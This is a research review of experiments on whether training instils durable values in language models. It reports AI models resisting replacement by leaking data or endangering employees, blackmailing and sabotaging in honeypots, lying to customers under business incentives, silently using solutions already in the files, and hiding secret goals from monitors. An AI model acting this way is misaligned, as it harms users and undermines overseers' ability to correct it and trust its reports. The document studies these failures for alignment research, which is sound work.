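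Across six models and two values, the extra effect was clearly above zero in six of the twelve cases and marginally so in a seventh. In Llama it was 16 points for the America documents but slightly negative for the affordability ones, while in Mistral-Nemo it was 1 point for America and 20 for affordability. Each case came from a single training run. The argument that examples underdetermine a value doesn't depend on these results, but they suggest that training on documents is an erratic way to choose between values, at least in small models.

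### From chats to office email

Li and colleagues also tried the method on more serious conduct. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were short chats that involved no such situation. The documents discussed a spec about self-preservation, including how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify every means. The spec also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

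Training on documents and examples together cut misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. With examples alone, even ones that included written reasoning, the rates were 48% and 14%. Adding the documents therefore lowered the rate by 43 percentage points in the first model and 7 in the second. Baines and colleagues later trained their own version of Qwen2.5 and got 6%, so this result seems more robust than the cheese result.

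These models, though, had learned to act as assistants before they were trained on the documents, as one of the researchers explained in the forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*. The default is to train on the documents first, when a model has no identity yet.

Documents also reduced the number of examples a model needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained with the documents matched models trained on examples alone while using 10 to 60 times fewer examples. At the largest numbers of examples, however, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents if the examples included reasoning. Both versions then showed almost no misconduct, so either the documents mainly reduce the number of examples needed or the test had become too easy to show any other benefit.

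This convergence gives the domain-adaptation account only limited support. Enough examples fixed the problem, as the account's defenders would expect, but the examples were chats and the problem was in agentic work.

### Rules, subrules and reasons

To find out which part of a spec reduces misconduct, Li and colleagues wrote three versions with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third divided the rules into detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Both longer versions led to less misconduct than the rules alone.

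Reasons were better than subrules at preventing a model from reinterpreting its own rules to justify something harmful. In Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. A list of rules can leave gaps for a model to exploit, and a gap is harder to find in a rule whose purpose is explained. Subrules also helped, by covering more cases, as the domain-adaptation account recommends.

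Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, made a similar comparison and found little difference. They trained gpt-oss-20b on the same rules with no reasons, with the reason that the model's constitution assigned them, or with reasons based on American interests. The three versions behaved about equally well, and later training that rewarded rule-breaking affected them similarly. The study covers one model, with one round of training on each set of rules. Its reasons were also odd. The model was supposed to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which doesn't explain why harm is bad for the people who suffer it. The result may show only that a poor reason adds little to a rule.

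### Two per cent of contrary examples

Baines and colleagues built a larger version of the cheese experiment, set in a fictional world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. The clerk can either follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had less work, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned both versions on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice.

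In new cases where the motives conflicted, the charter version followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit version chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. These results are much clearer than the cheese results. But replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that fitted only the opposite motive reduced charter-following to 13% in the charter version and profit-seeking to 46% in the profit version. In conversation, the charter version still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

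The training data makes the reversal less surprising. Choosing the cheapest crew was now right in all 8,192 examples, whereas following the charter was right in only 98%. The other 164 examples were the only ones that distinguished between the two motives, so a model that learns from examples ought to give them a lot of weight.

Their repeat of the email test is more worrying, because 98% of the examples clearly showed good conduct. Replacing the other 2% with bad examples still raised misconduct in Qwen2.5 from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, misconduct was 65%, so the documents gave partial protection. Developers who fine-tune on millions of conversations can hardly be sure that none of them show bad conduct.

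The clerk experiment also tested whether documents can teach a rule that no fine-tuning example demonstrates. The examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, while the documents covered all seven. With the documents, GLM followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% without them. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model followed them 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed worked cases of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. Documents can therefore teach conduct that the fine-tuning examples don't cover, but much of the effect seems to come from the worked cases in the documents.

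### Near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic put reasons into the fine-tuning examples. They used the same blackmail, sabotage and framing honeypots (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave) as in their experiment with tool definitions. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

To reduce the misconduct, the researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted and trained the model on those. Misconduct fell only to 15%, even though this data is close to ideal on the domain-adaptation account.

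They then added an instruction encouraging openness, honesty and respect for rules, generated new responses to the scenarios, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI resisted temptation in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it more often explained its ethical reasons. The explanations were in the visible responses because these datasets contained no hidden reasoning.

| Training data | Amount | Misconduct |
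|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Near-copies, good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, with reasoning about values | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising. Three million tokens of advice had as much effect as 85 million tokens of near-copies. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only advises. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants to loosen a rule that requires human approval for drastic defensive measures. Claude declines to name a new threshold, asks what caused the accident that led to the rule, and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it.

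Training on the advice also improved conduct more widely, giving the best overall score on an automated test of many kinds of misbehaviour, ahead of both sets of near-copies. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near-copies of the honeypots. After this, Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but its low blackmail rate was a poor sign of how it behaved elsewhere. It misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

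Defenders of the domain-adaptation account can reply that a fine-tuned model learns to imitate a whole response, so the first near-copies may have been poor examples even though the final action was right. The past-tense repair of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a similar weakness, since every refusal was the same one-sentence apology. This reply explains why adding reasons improved the near-copies, but not the effect of the advice, where both the situation and the kind of response were further from the test.

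Reasons alone may not explain the improvement, however. As a last step, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's published account of the character it wants Claude to have. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no training. The earlier drafts presumably contained reasons too, because their prompt already encouraged answers in line with the constitution. So a model may need examples of good judgement, not just any ethical reasoning.

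### An AI by another name

The domain-adaptation account also does not easily explain why Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in the sabotage scenario when the AI had another name. Kutasov and colleagues chose the other names at random, and the model misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude too.

Changing the AI's name is almost a pure case of covariate shift, because sabotage is wrong whatever the AI is called. Judging by the text, the shift is also tiny. The persona account from Marks and colleagues explains the result more easily, since safety training had shaped a character called Claude and not the other AIs in the pretraining text, many of which come from science fiction.

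Developers may be able to improve a model's conduct by changing what it expects of AIs in general. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many concerned ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large mixture of the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

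But a model can learn about a character without taking it on. After this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Where the documents stopped working

Tice and colleagues had already reported that synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs improve conduct. Their test questions describe a situation and offer two actions, one good and one bad. For each of 2,671 questions, they generated about 2,800 documents that show an AI making the good choice in a similar situation and usually explain why it rejected the bad one. After ordinary post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

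Documents about misbehaving AIs had less effect. They raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51% before post-training, and made no difference on questions without matching documents. Removing most text about AI from the pretraining data lowered the rate to 31%, a smaller drop than adding good examples produced.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same data on a more capable model. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and made three versions: one trained on the documents about good AIs, one trained on the documents about bad AIs, and one trained on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions.

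On the two-choice questions, the versions ranked as expected, with those trained on good documents best and those trained on bad documents worst. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller still on the questions without matching documents.

The pattern did not hold in seven chat tests, on topics including deception, blackmail and removing safety checks. On five of them, models trained on good and bad documents scored similarly. The model trained on good documents did better on blackmail, but the one trained on bad documents did better on concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained without the documents. On agentic tasks, such as impossible coding problems where a model could cheat, the three models did not differ significantly on average. Further reinforcement learning affected conduct more than either set of documents did.

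Surprisingly, documents about misbehaving AIs sometimes improve a model's conduct. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both sets of documents make misconduct a more prominent topic for the model, which could make good conduct easier to learn later. The documents may also have made the models better at noticing tests, in which case the scores overstate the improvement. Tice and colleagues similarly found that, after post-training, their model trained on the bad documents made fewer bad choices than the model with no added documents.

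The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the rest of the disagreement:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | About the size of o4-mini |
| Documents | 5.5 billion tokens throughout training, or 500 million late in training | 340 million tokens after pretraining |
| Other text alongside them | Yes | No |
| Later training | Fine-tuning and DPO, including safety examples | Fine-tuning and RL for reasoning, with no safety training |
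| Tests | Two-choice questions | The same questions, plus chats and agentic tasks |

The difference between the two studies' results probably comes mostly from their tests. Where both studies used the same questions, they found the same order, and Tice and colleagues never tested the chats and agentic tasks where the effect disappeared. Their models were too weak for such tasks. The amount of text is a less likely cause, since 500 million tokens late in training produced most of the benefit in their study. OpenAI's models also made far fewer bad choices to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

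OpenAI sensibly left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, but its absence may matter a great deal. In the email experiments, documents worked best alongside examples of good conduct, and the reinforcement learning that preserved Anthropic's improvements was aimed at harmlessness. If documents mainly influence what a model learns from later examples, OpenAI's models had few relevant examples to learn from. Other experiments suggest that the method of later training matters too. When Baines and colleagues replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in their fictional shipping world, and the model did not reason before answering, the advantage of the charter documents shrank from 34 points to 8.

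Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) reports results that fall between the other companies' findings. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its good traits and on chats that showed those traits. The chats improved results on all four safety tests, which included agentic work and long conversations with users suffering from delusions. The documents improved results on most of the tests, often adding to the benefit of the chats, but only after weeks of failed attempts. Models from the early attempts could list the traits but didn't reliably act on them.

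OpenAI's result is the most direct evidence in this group for the domain-adaptation account, because the effect of one set of documents weakened as the tests became less similar to those documents. But Anthropic's advice data succeeded despite being very different from the honeypots, which shows that similarity isn't always decisive. The advice required the same kind of judgement as the honeypots, while the fictional scenarios resembled the two-choice questions in form and may have taught little beyond that form.

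### Compassion and the subject of later training

Values that a model learns from documents also need to persist through later training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose to study compassion for animals because ordinary safety training mostly ignores it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77% on their test after training on about 3,000 documents, and 40% after training on questions and answers with similar content. This comparison favours the documents because they contained about 5.1 million tokens of relevant text, against 0.2 million in the answers. The documents' advantage disappeared after the model trained on 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions.

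Seawell and colleagues followed this up by comparing helpfulness data with coding data, using 5,000 English examples of each. The table also includes the scores in other languages, which come from 84 questions.

| Later training | English questions | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| General helpfulness | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 48.6% |

The gap between the two kinds of training was almost as large in other languages as in English. In one question, a farmer asks how to deal with several hundred wild horses damaging the land. The helpfulness model gave only practical advice on culling and fencing. The coding model also put culling first, but mentioned the ethical difficulties and suggested fertility control and adoption.

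Reinforcement learning produced a gap in the same direction. Scores on the English questions fell to 15.4% after helpfulness training and 30.3% after coding training. Coding training still halved the original score, so it doesn't preserve compassion under every method. The two runs used different models to score the answers, which could account for part of the gap.

Seawell and colleagues argue that helpfulness training interferes more because it uses the same parts of the model as compassion does. That is plausible, but they didn't measure the overlap. The helpfulness data may instead have been worse. On the test's control questions, the helpfulness model scored 22%, compared with 56% before training and 78% for the coding model, which suggests a broader loss of ability. The study also had no third subject, such as mathematics, to show whether coding is unusually safe or helpfulness unusually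 harmful.

The researchers also infer that compassion is more deeply embedded than moral reasoning and so carries over better between languages, but the numbers don't support this very well. On a separate test of general moral reasoning, the coding model beat the helpfulness model by 25.5 points in English, and the two were about level when the test included Malay and Hindi. But in the multilingual run, the coding model led by only 2.8 points on the English questions. Most of its lead had disappeared even in English, so something besides language must have differed between the two runs.

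The compassion results don't fully support either account. English training raised or lowered compassion in Hebrew and Vietnamese too, so the model doesn't seem to have learned it separately for each language. But training on 5,000 ordinary examples of answering questions and summarising text removed much of it, whereas a person with a settled disposition to compassion wouldn't lose it by doing a few weeks of similar work.

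## Is there one representation of truth or many?

Honesty allows a more direct test than compassion does. Researchers can look inside a model for the difference between statements it represents as true and those it represents as false, then check whether that difference is the same in geography, logic and flattery. Separate signals would fit the view that models learn values subject by subject, while a shared signal would fit the view that honesty is a general disposition. A shared signal wouldn't prove that view, because a model also needs to represent what is true in order to lie well.

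Researchers have disagreed for years about whether language models have one representation of truth or many, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues recount in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). In 2023 Marks and Tegmark found that a simple probe could separate true statements from false ones in a model's activations, which suggested a single "truth direction". Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such probes failed on statements containing "not", and other groups found that the directions for different tasks were almost unrelated. Later work partly supported the original idea. One group explained the failures on negation by representing truth with two dimensions instead of one, and another trained probes on more than 40 datasets at once and found that they worked on new tasks.

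### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five types. Definitional truths hold because of what words mean (a triangle has three sides), and empirical truths are facts about the world. Logical truths follow by inference, and fictional truths hold within a story (Peter Pan can fly). For ethical truth, the model labeled a described action as wrong or not wrong.

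They also built two sets of lies. The first contains sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice science question and treat its answer as its belief.
2. Ask again, but add a biography of an expert who prefers a different answer. If the model switches to the expert's answer, count that as a lie.
3. For comparison, use the same question and expert, but have the expert prefer the model's original answer. The model can now agree honestly.

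The model agrees with the user in both versions, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement. For the same reason, honest agreements make up 29% of the non-sycophantic examples in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

In the second set, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user now expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies. They call this expectation-inverted lying.

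They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for one set and tested them on the others, scoring each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest statement. For example, if a probe gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest statements scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower figure means the probe tends to rank honest statements above lies.

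Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement. Probes carried over well among the five types of truth, with an AUROC of 0.99 from definitional to empirical statements, but their scores fell to about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A single probe trained on all the sets still did well on all of them.

The expectation-inverted set is the weaker evidence of the two. Most people wouldn't call "Paris is the capital of France" a lie, even when the speaker is playing a liar. A probe trained on this set scored about 0.28 on the five types, as we would expect if it partly tracked literal truth and the labels had reversed its scores.

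The sycophancy result has a different weakness. An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that defers to a physics professor on a hard question may now represent the professor's answer as true. If so, a truth probe should not mark that answer as false. Llama switched answers in only 8.5% of cases, and did so more often when it had been unsure or wrong to begin with. The result was the same when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. Switching on those questions produced errors, but the model may still have represented the wrong answers as true.

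### What a failed transfer can prove

Suppose a model's activations consisted of two numbers. For plain facts, the first number is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the second is always 0. For replies to an expert, the first number is always 0, and the second is 1 if the reply is honest and −1 if it is sycophantic. A probe trained on facts that uses only the first number would do no better than chance at detecting sycophancy. But the sum of the two numbers is 1 for every true statement or honest reply and −1 for every false or sycophantic one. A direction that works for both cases therefore exists, but nothing in the factual training data favors it over the first number alone.

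Ying and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue that failed transfer doesn't disprove a general truth direction. They are right, but the example also shows that a general direction may mean little. In this imaginary model, the signals for facts and flattery are unrelated, and the sum works only because it combines them. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their own general direction may be a similar combination. A harder test is to train a probe on every kind of falsehood except one and try it on the one left out. The results from probes trained on 40 datasets are encouraging here, though Ying and colleagues warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

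They also looked for shared and separate signals by training a probe on all the sets, removing its direction from the activations, and training another on what was left. The first five directions they found this way all worked across the sets. The first was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on a test about insider trading. After removing these directions, and others that only some of the sets shared, they trained a new probe for each set. Each probe was accurate on its own set and close to guessing on everything else.

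Llama therefore has some signals of falsehood that work across many areas and others that work in only one. Ying and colleagues call this a spectrum, and it explains how earlier researchers could reach opposite conclusions from sound experiments.

A follow-up study suggests that the shared part may be related to character. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes transfer better between datasets when they use only the main directions in which activations vary between the roles a model can play. This fits the persona account from Marks and colleagues.

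### Measuring the distance between probes

The domain-adaptation account still lacks a good measure of distance. The cosine between the directions of two probes, the obvious candidate, was near zero for most pairs, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly.

Ying and colleagues replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine. Let w_A and w_B be the directions of the two probes, and let Σ be the covariance of the test data, which records how much the activations vary and which parts vary together. Then

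cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)).

The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposed. But suppose the first number in the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Differences in the second number then hardly matter, and the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or 0.83. This correction matters a great deal in Llama, whose activations have 8,192 numbers but vary mainly along fewer than 200 directions.

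The new measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It also did much better than the cosine in simulations with five data distributions.

The Mahalanobis cosine is the right kind of distance for domain adaptation because it directly measures how far two rules agree on the target. It equals the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test examples, so directions in which the data barely varies have little effect on it. The ordinary cosine, like the L1 distance that Ben-David and colleagues rejected, counts differences that don't matter to the rules being compared.

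That also makes the close fit less impressive. The second probe already separates truth from falsehood almost perfectly in the target domain, so any probe whose scores track it closely must do well there too. And training the second probe requires labelled examples from the target domain, which anyone who has them can use to test the first probe directly. The measure is therefore a good explanation of why a probe failed, but it can't be used to predict failure in a domain that nobody has labelled.

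### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment on base models. With slightly different settings, probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophancy in both the 70B and 8B Llama base models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. Post-training seems to have moved sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods. In two Qwen models, the change appeared only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly.

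They suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do, but the shift and the increased flattery could also be separate effects of the same training.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that sycophancy and other falsehoods have more in common than probes reveal. Pandey studied attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, in twelve open models. For each model, Pandey compared the heads that responded most strongly when a user stated a false belief with those that responded most strongly to a false statement on its own. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same.

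Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but left its accuracy at judging facts almost unchanged (69% before, 70% after). Silencing the heads had no such clear effect in 70-billion-parameter models. Pandey attributes this to larger models spreading the same work over more parts.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Pandey measured activations at the end of the prompt, when the model had just read a false claim, while Ying and colleagues measured them during the model's own answer. A model could represent the user's mistake as usual and then represent its own agreement differently. The same heads can also carry different signals. When users gave opinions on questions with no factual answer, many of the same heads were involved, but they produced a direction unrelated to the one for factual error.

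Pandey's results also make it less likely that every sycophantic answer reflects a change in what the model represents as true, since the sign of an error was present before the model agreed. They resemble the finding that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

### Knowing and saying

A direction that lets researchers read truth may do little to make a model tell it. Ying and colleagues added various truth directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and measured its preference for the right answer over a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions:

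log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Directions specific to one domain raised the log-odds of the right answer by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered them by 0.07. A rise of 0.05 increases the odds by only about 5%, and it mostly made the model surer of answers it already favoured. The questions were factual, which suited most of the specific directions, whereas the general direction mixed facts with sycophancy. The result is a reason to doubt that one adjustment could make a model truthful everywhere, but it concerns the model's confidence in facts more than its willingness to state them.

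Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured that willingness by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. The test works like this:

1. Give the model a reason to state something false, for example by asking it to write publicity for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.
2. In separate conversations, ask about the same fact three times with no pressure. For yes-or-no facts, also ask two related questions. If the answers are consistent, treat them as the model's belief, B.
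3. Have another model extract the claim, S, that the first model made under pressure. If S contradicts B, count it as a lie.

The test therefore measures honesty separately from accuracy. Ren and colleagues also left out prompts that might change a model's beliefs, such as claims of new evidence, so the doubt about the sycophancy set does not apply to this test.

Of the models in the published ranking, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

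Later scores are much higher. They range from about 42% to 96% on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples. But the score is the share of cases without a lie, so it also counts evasive answers and cases where the model has no stable belief. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post that finds a modest link between ability and honesty on this leaderboard, objects to this scoring. The objection is strong because Scale Labs puts evasive answers and cases without a stable belief at roughly 25% to 35% of the total, so even a model that scores 96% may have plainly told the truth only about 70% of the time.

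Progress in honesty has not been steady either. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results from April 2026, gives an honesty rate of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a lower rate for that model than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt called for it, Mythos 5.1 wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, it identified these claims as false, then treated the request as "low-harm".

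One could say the model was following the developer's instructions and not lying, particularly if nobody is likely to believe the text. Still, it clearly had the relevant knowledge.

Other tests of the same model gave mixed results on honesty, which a single score would hide. In Anthropic's automated audit, it was less sycophantic than earlier models and less likely to say it had finished a task when it hadn't. But in coding tasks where the files already contained the solution, it used the solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

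Customer service gives models a more practical reason to lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, 112 cases in eight services, including airline refunds and health insurance. A model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. If it answers correctly, it deals with the customer under instructions that either give it a business reason to withhold what is owed or tell it to lie. The table shows results for customers with a medium level of trust.

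| Model | Knew what was owed | Lied given an incentive | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 43.8% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.6% | 52.2% | 85.9% |

With no incentive to lie, the models made false claims at most about 2% of the time, so ignorance can't explain the higher figures. Some of the lies were about side issues, such as an invented fee, and in a third of the dialogues where a model lied under an incentive, it also mentioned at some point what the customer was owed. The services in which models lied most also varied by model. If some services were simply far from ordinary honesty training, we might expect most models to fail in the same ones, although each company's training data is different.

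### Does honesty training carry over?

OpenAI's health-only training made a model somewhat less deceptive in its reasoning on other subjects, but that training rewarded many traits at once. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained one narrow form of honesty in *Spilling the Beans*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The assistant gave a wrong answer in half of them, but in every conversation the user then asked whether the answer was correct, and the assistant replied truthfully.

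They then gave the model long tasks with a secret second goal. For example, while planning a day trip, it also had to share the user's location with an outside email address and keep this confidential. Before the training, the model always denied having a hidden goal. Afterwards it nearly always admitted to having one, and it almost never confessed to one when it had none. The F1 score, which is 1 when a test catches every case without false alarms, rose from 0 to 0.98.

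The habit of confessing carried over from two-turn trivia to tasks of 20 to 150 turns, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that good conduct fades with distance from the training examples. However, the questions that best drew out confessions resembled those in training. The model confessed most readily when the researchers began with a constrained multiple-choice question, and it denied more when they began with open questions.

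The training also did not change the rest of the model's conduct. The model pursued its secret goals as successfully as before and hid them from a monitor just as well. It had learned to confess when asked, which is only part of honesty, since an honest assistant would not have secretly shared the user's location.

Pandey used DPO to train two models against sycophancy. Sycophancy fell by 93% in Mistral-7B and 46% in Gemma-2-2B, but probes transferred between sycophancy and other falsehoods about as well as before. The training changed what the models did about an error without much changing how they represented it. A probe for truth is therefore a poor way to check whether honesty training has worked.

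KnownLieBench had less success. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the model's own dialogues in which the customer received what was owed, and the model's rate of lying under an incentive fell from 51% to 40% on cases left out of training. In one of these cases, the original model had invented a rule about store credit to avoid refunding a customer's card, and the trained model issued the refund. Training instead on dialogues that a judge had marked as free of lies lowered the rate only from 47% to 45%.

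The drop to 40% was the only clear change in lying among ten comparisons on this model, so the result needs to be replicated. The new cases also came from the same eight services, so they test transfer to new customers more than to new subjects. Training that favoured the company didn't clearly increase lying either, so the small effects may be mostly due to how little training the model received.

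Models can also become more honest without any further training. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models realistic dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, and found that reasoning before answering consistently made them more honest. The content of the reasoning often predicted the final choice poorly. Rewording the question, sampling another answer or adding noise to the activations was more likely to change deceptive answers than honest ones.

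This supports the disposition account more than the training experiments do, because it suggests that these models tend to return to honesty when something disrupts a lie. A strong enough instruction can still override this tendency, as it did when Mythos 5.1 reasoned that a claim was false and made it anyway.

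## Honesty as a disposition: the philosophers and the schoolchildren

A model has a disposition to be honest if it tends to be honest and lies only when something interferes. Philosophers have long argued about what such claims mean, mostly using people and drinking glasses as examples. In the 1920s two psychologists gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, partly to find out whether honesty is a single disposition.

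### More than one way to show it

Some dispositions show themselves in only one way. Sugar is soluble, so it dissolves in water. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that many mental qualities were dispositions that show themselves in many different ways, which philosophers call multi-track. *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012) points out that he described intelligence in terms of dispositions whose exercises are "indefinitely heterogeneous". Daniel Dennett gives an everyday example in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*. If you have money in an account, the bank is disposed to pay your bills up to a certain amount, give you cash from its machines, charge you at a certain rate, and so on with no obvious end.

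A single action is weak evidence of a multi-track disposition. Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), imagines a boy who has never heard the rules of chess and happens to make a legal move with his knight. Nobody could tell from the move alone that he doesn't know the game, and reciting the rules wouldn't prove that he did. A boy who knows how to play makes legal moves and protests when his opponent makes an illegal one, even if he has forgotten how to state the rules.

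People show honesty in even more ways. In *Virtue Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003), Hursthouse and Pettigrove describe a virtue as a disposition to "notice, expect, value, feel, desire, choose, act, and react" in certain ways. An honest person avoids cheating because it would be dishonest, not just because she might get caught. She also prefers honest colleagues and is upset when her family cheats somebody. Hursthouse and Pettigrove conclude that it is reckless to call a person honest after seeing one honest act, or even several similar ones.

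By this standard, refusal rates and honesty scores are weak evidence, because each measures one kind of act. The version of GPT-4.1 that learned to confess its hidden goals still secretly shared the user's location, so it had learned only one such act. We don't need to know whether language models feel anything to ask whether a model notices when honesty matters, reasons about it and acts accordingly.

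### An argument that honesty is not a domain

These ideas suggest an argument against treating honesty like legal text or Yoruba text:

1. A domain is a kind of input that people can pick out without moral words, for instance by its language, tense or subject.
2. The situations that call for honesty have nothing in common that people can describe without moral words.
3. Having a value means responding to what situations call for, in noticing and reasoning as well as in acting.
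4. So honesty is not a domain or a collection of domains, and a model can't acquire it simply by training on more of them.

The claim about domains is close to a definition. Calling "all situations that call for honesty" a domain would stretch the word, since nobody could collect examples from it without already knowing what honesty requires.

The claim that these situations have nothing else in common comes from John McDowell. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he argues that nobody can reduce a moral outlook to rules. However carefully people write the rules, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. In a later paper he added that there may be no way to group exactly the things a value word covers without using value words. Philosophers call this shapelessness. For example, people can be cruel by hurting an animal, mocking somebody who is easily upset or leaving a friend off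 a guest list, but a doctor who performs a painful spinal tap usually isn't being cruel. Honesty seems similar. An actor can say something false without lying, while the seller of a house nobody has lived in can mislead a buyer by truthfully saying that nobody has complained about the roof.

The examples are persuasive, but they don't prove the claim. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. The strongest conclusion he finds openly defended is that, for all we know, values are shapeless. He also argues that the difficulty isn't special to values, because philosophers have notoriously struggled to define even "horse" or "red" in independent terms.

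Programs learn to recognise horses from labelled pictures without being given a definition of a horse. So even if honesty is shapeless, a model may still be able to learn it from examples. Shapelessness shows at most that developers can't write down in advance what separates honest from dishonest conduct.

Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, finds it implausible that an outsider could learn which things insiders call cruel without engaging with the evaluations behind the word. Yet the judge models that scored answers to rewritten requests counted almost the same number of harmful answers as a human annotator. If models can apply such words to new cases as well as people do, either Roberts is wrong or the models have absorbed enough of the human outlook from text to no longer be outsiders.

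The claim about noticing and acting is more plausible in a mild form than in McDowell's. He identifies virtue with a kind of perception. On his view, a kind person who sees that a friend is in trouble skips a party to comfort her, and on that occasion the pleasure of the party doesn't count as a reason to go. Someone who notices the trouble but goes anyway doesn't clearly see what the kind person sees.

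Language models seem able to notice harm without acting on it. Role-play prompts left one model's signal for harm intact but suppressed its signal for refusal. McDowell's defenders could say that the model's perception was clouded, but they would need evidence of this besides the failure to act. It is safer to say that a value includes both noticing and acting.

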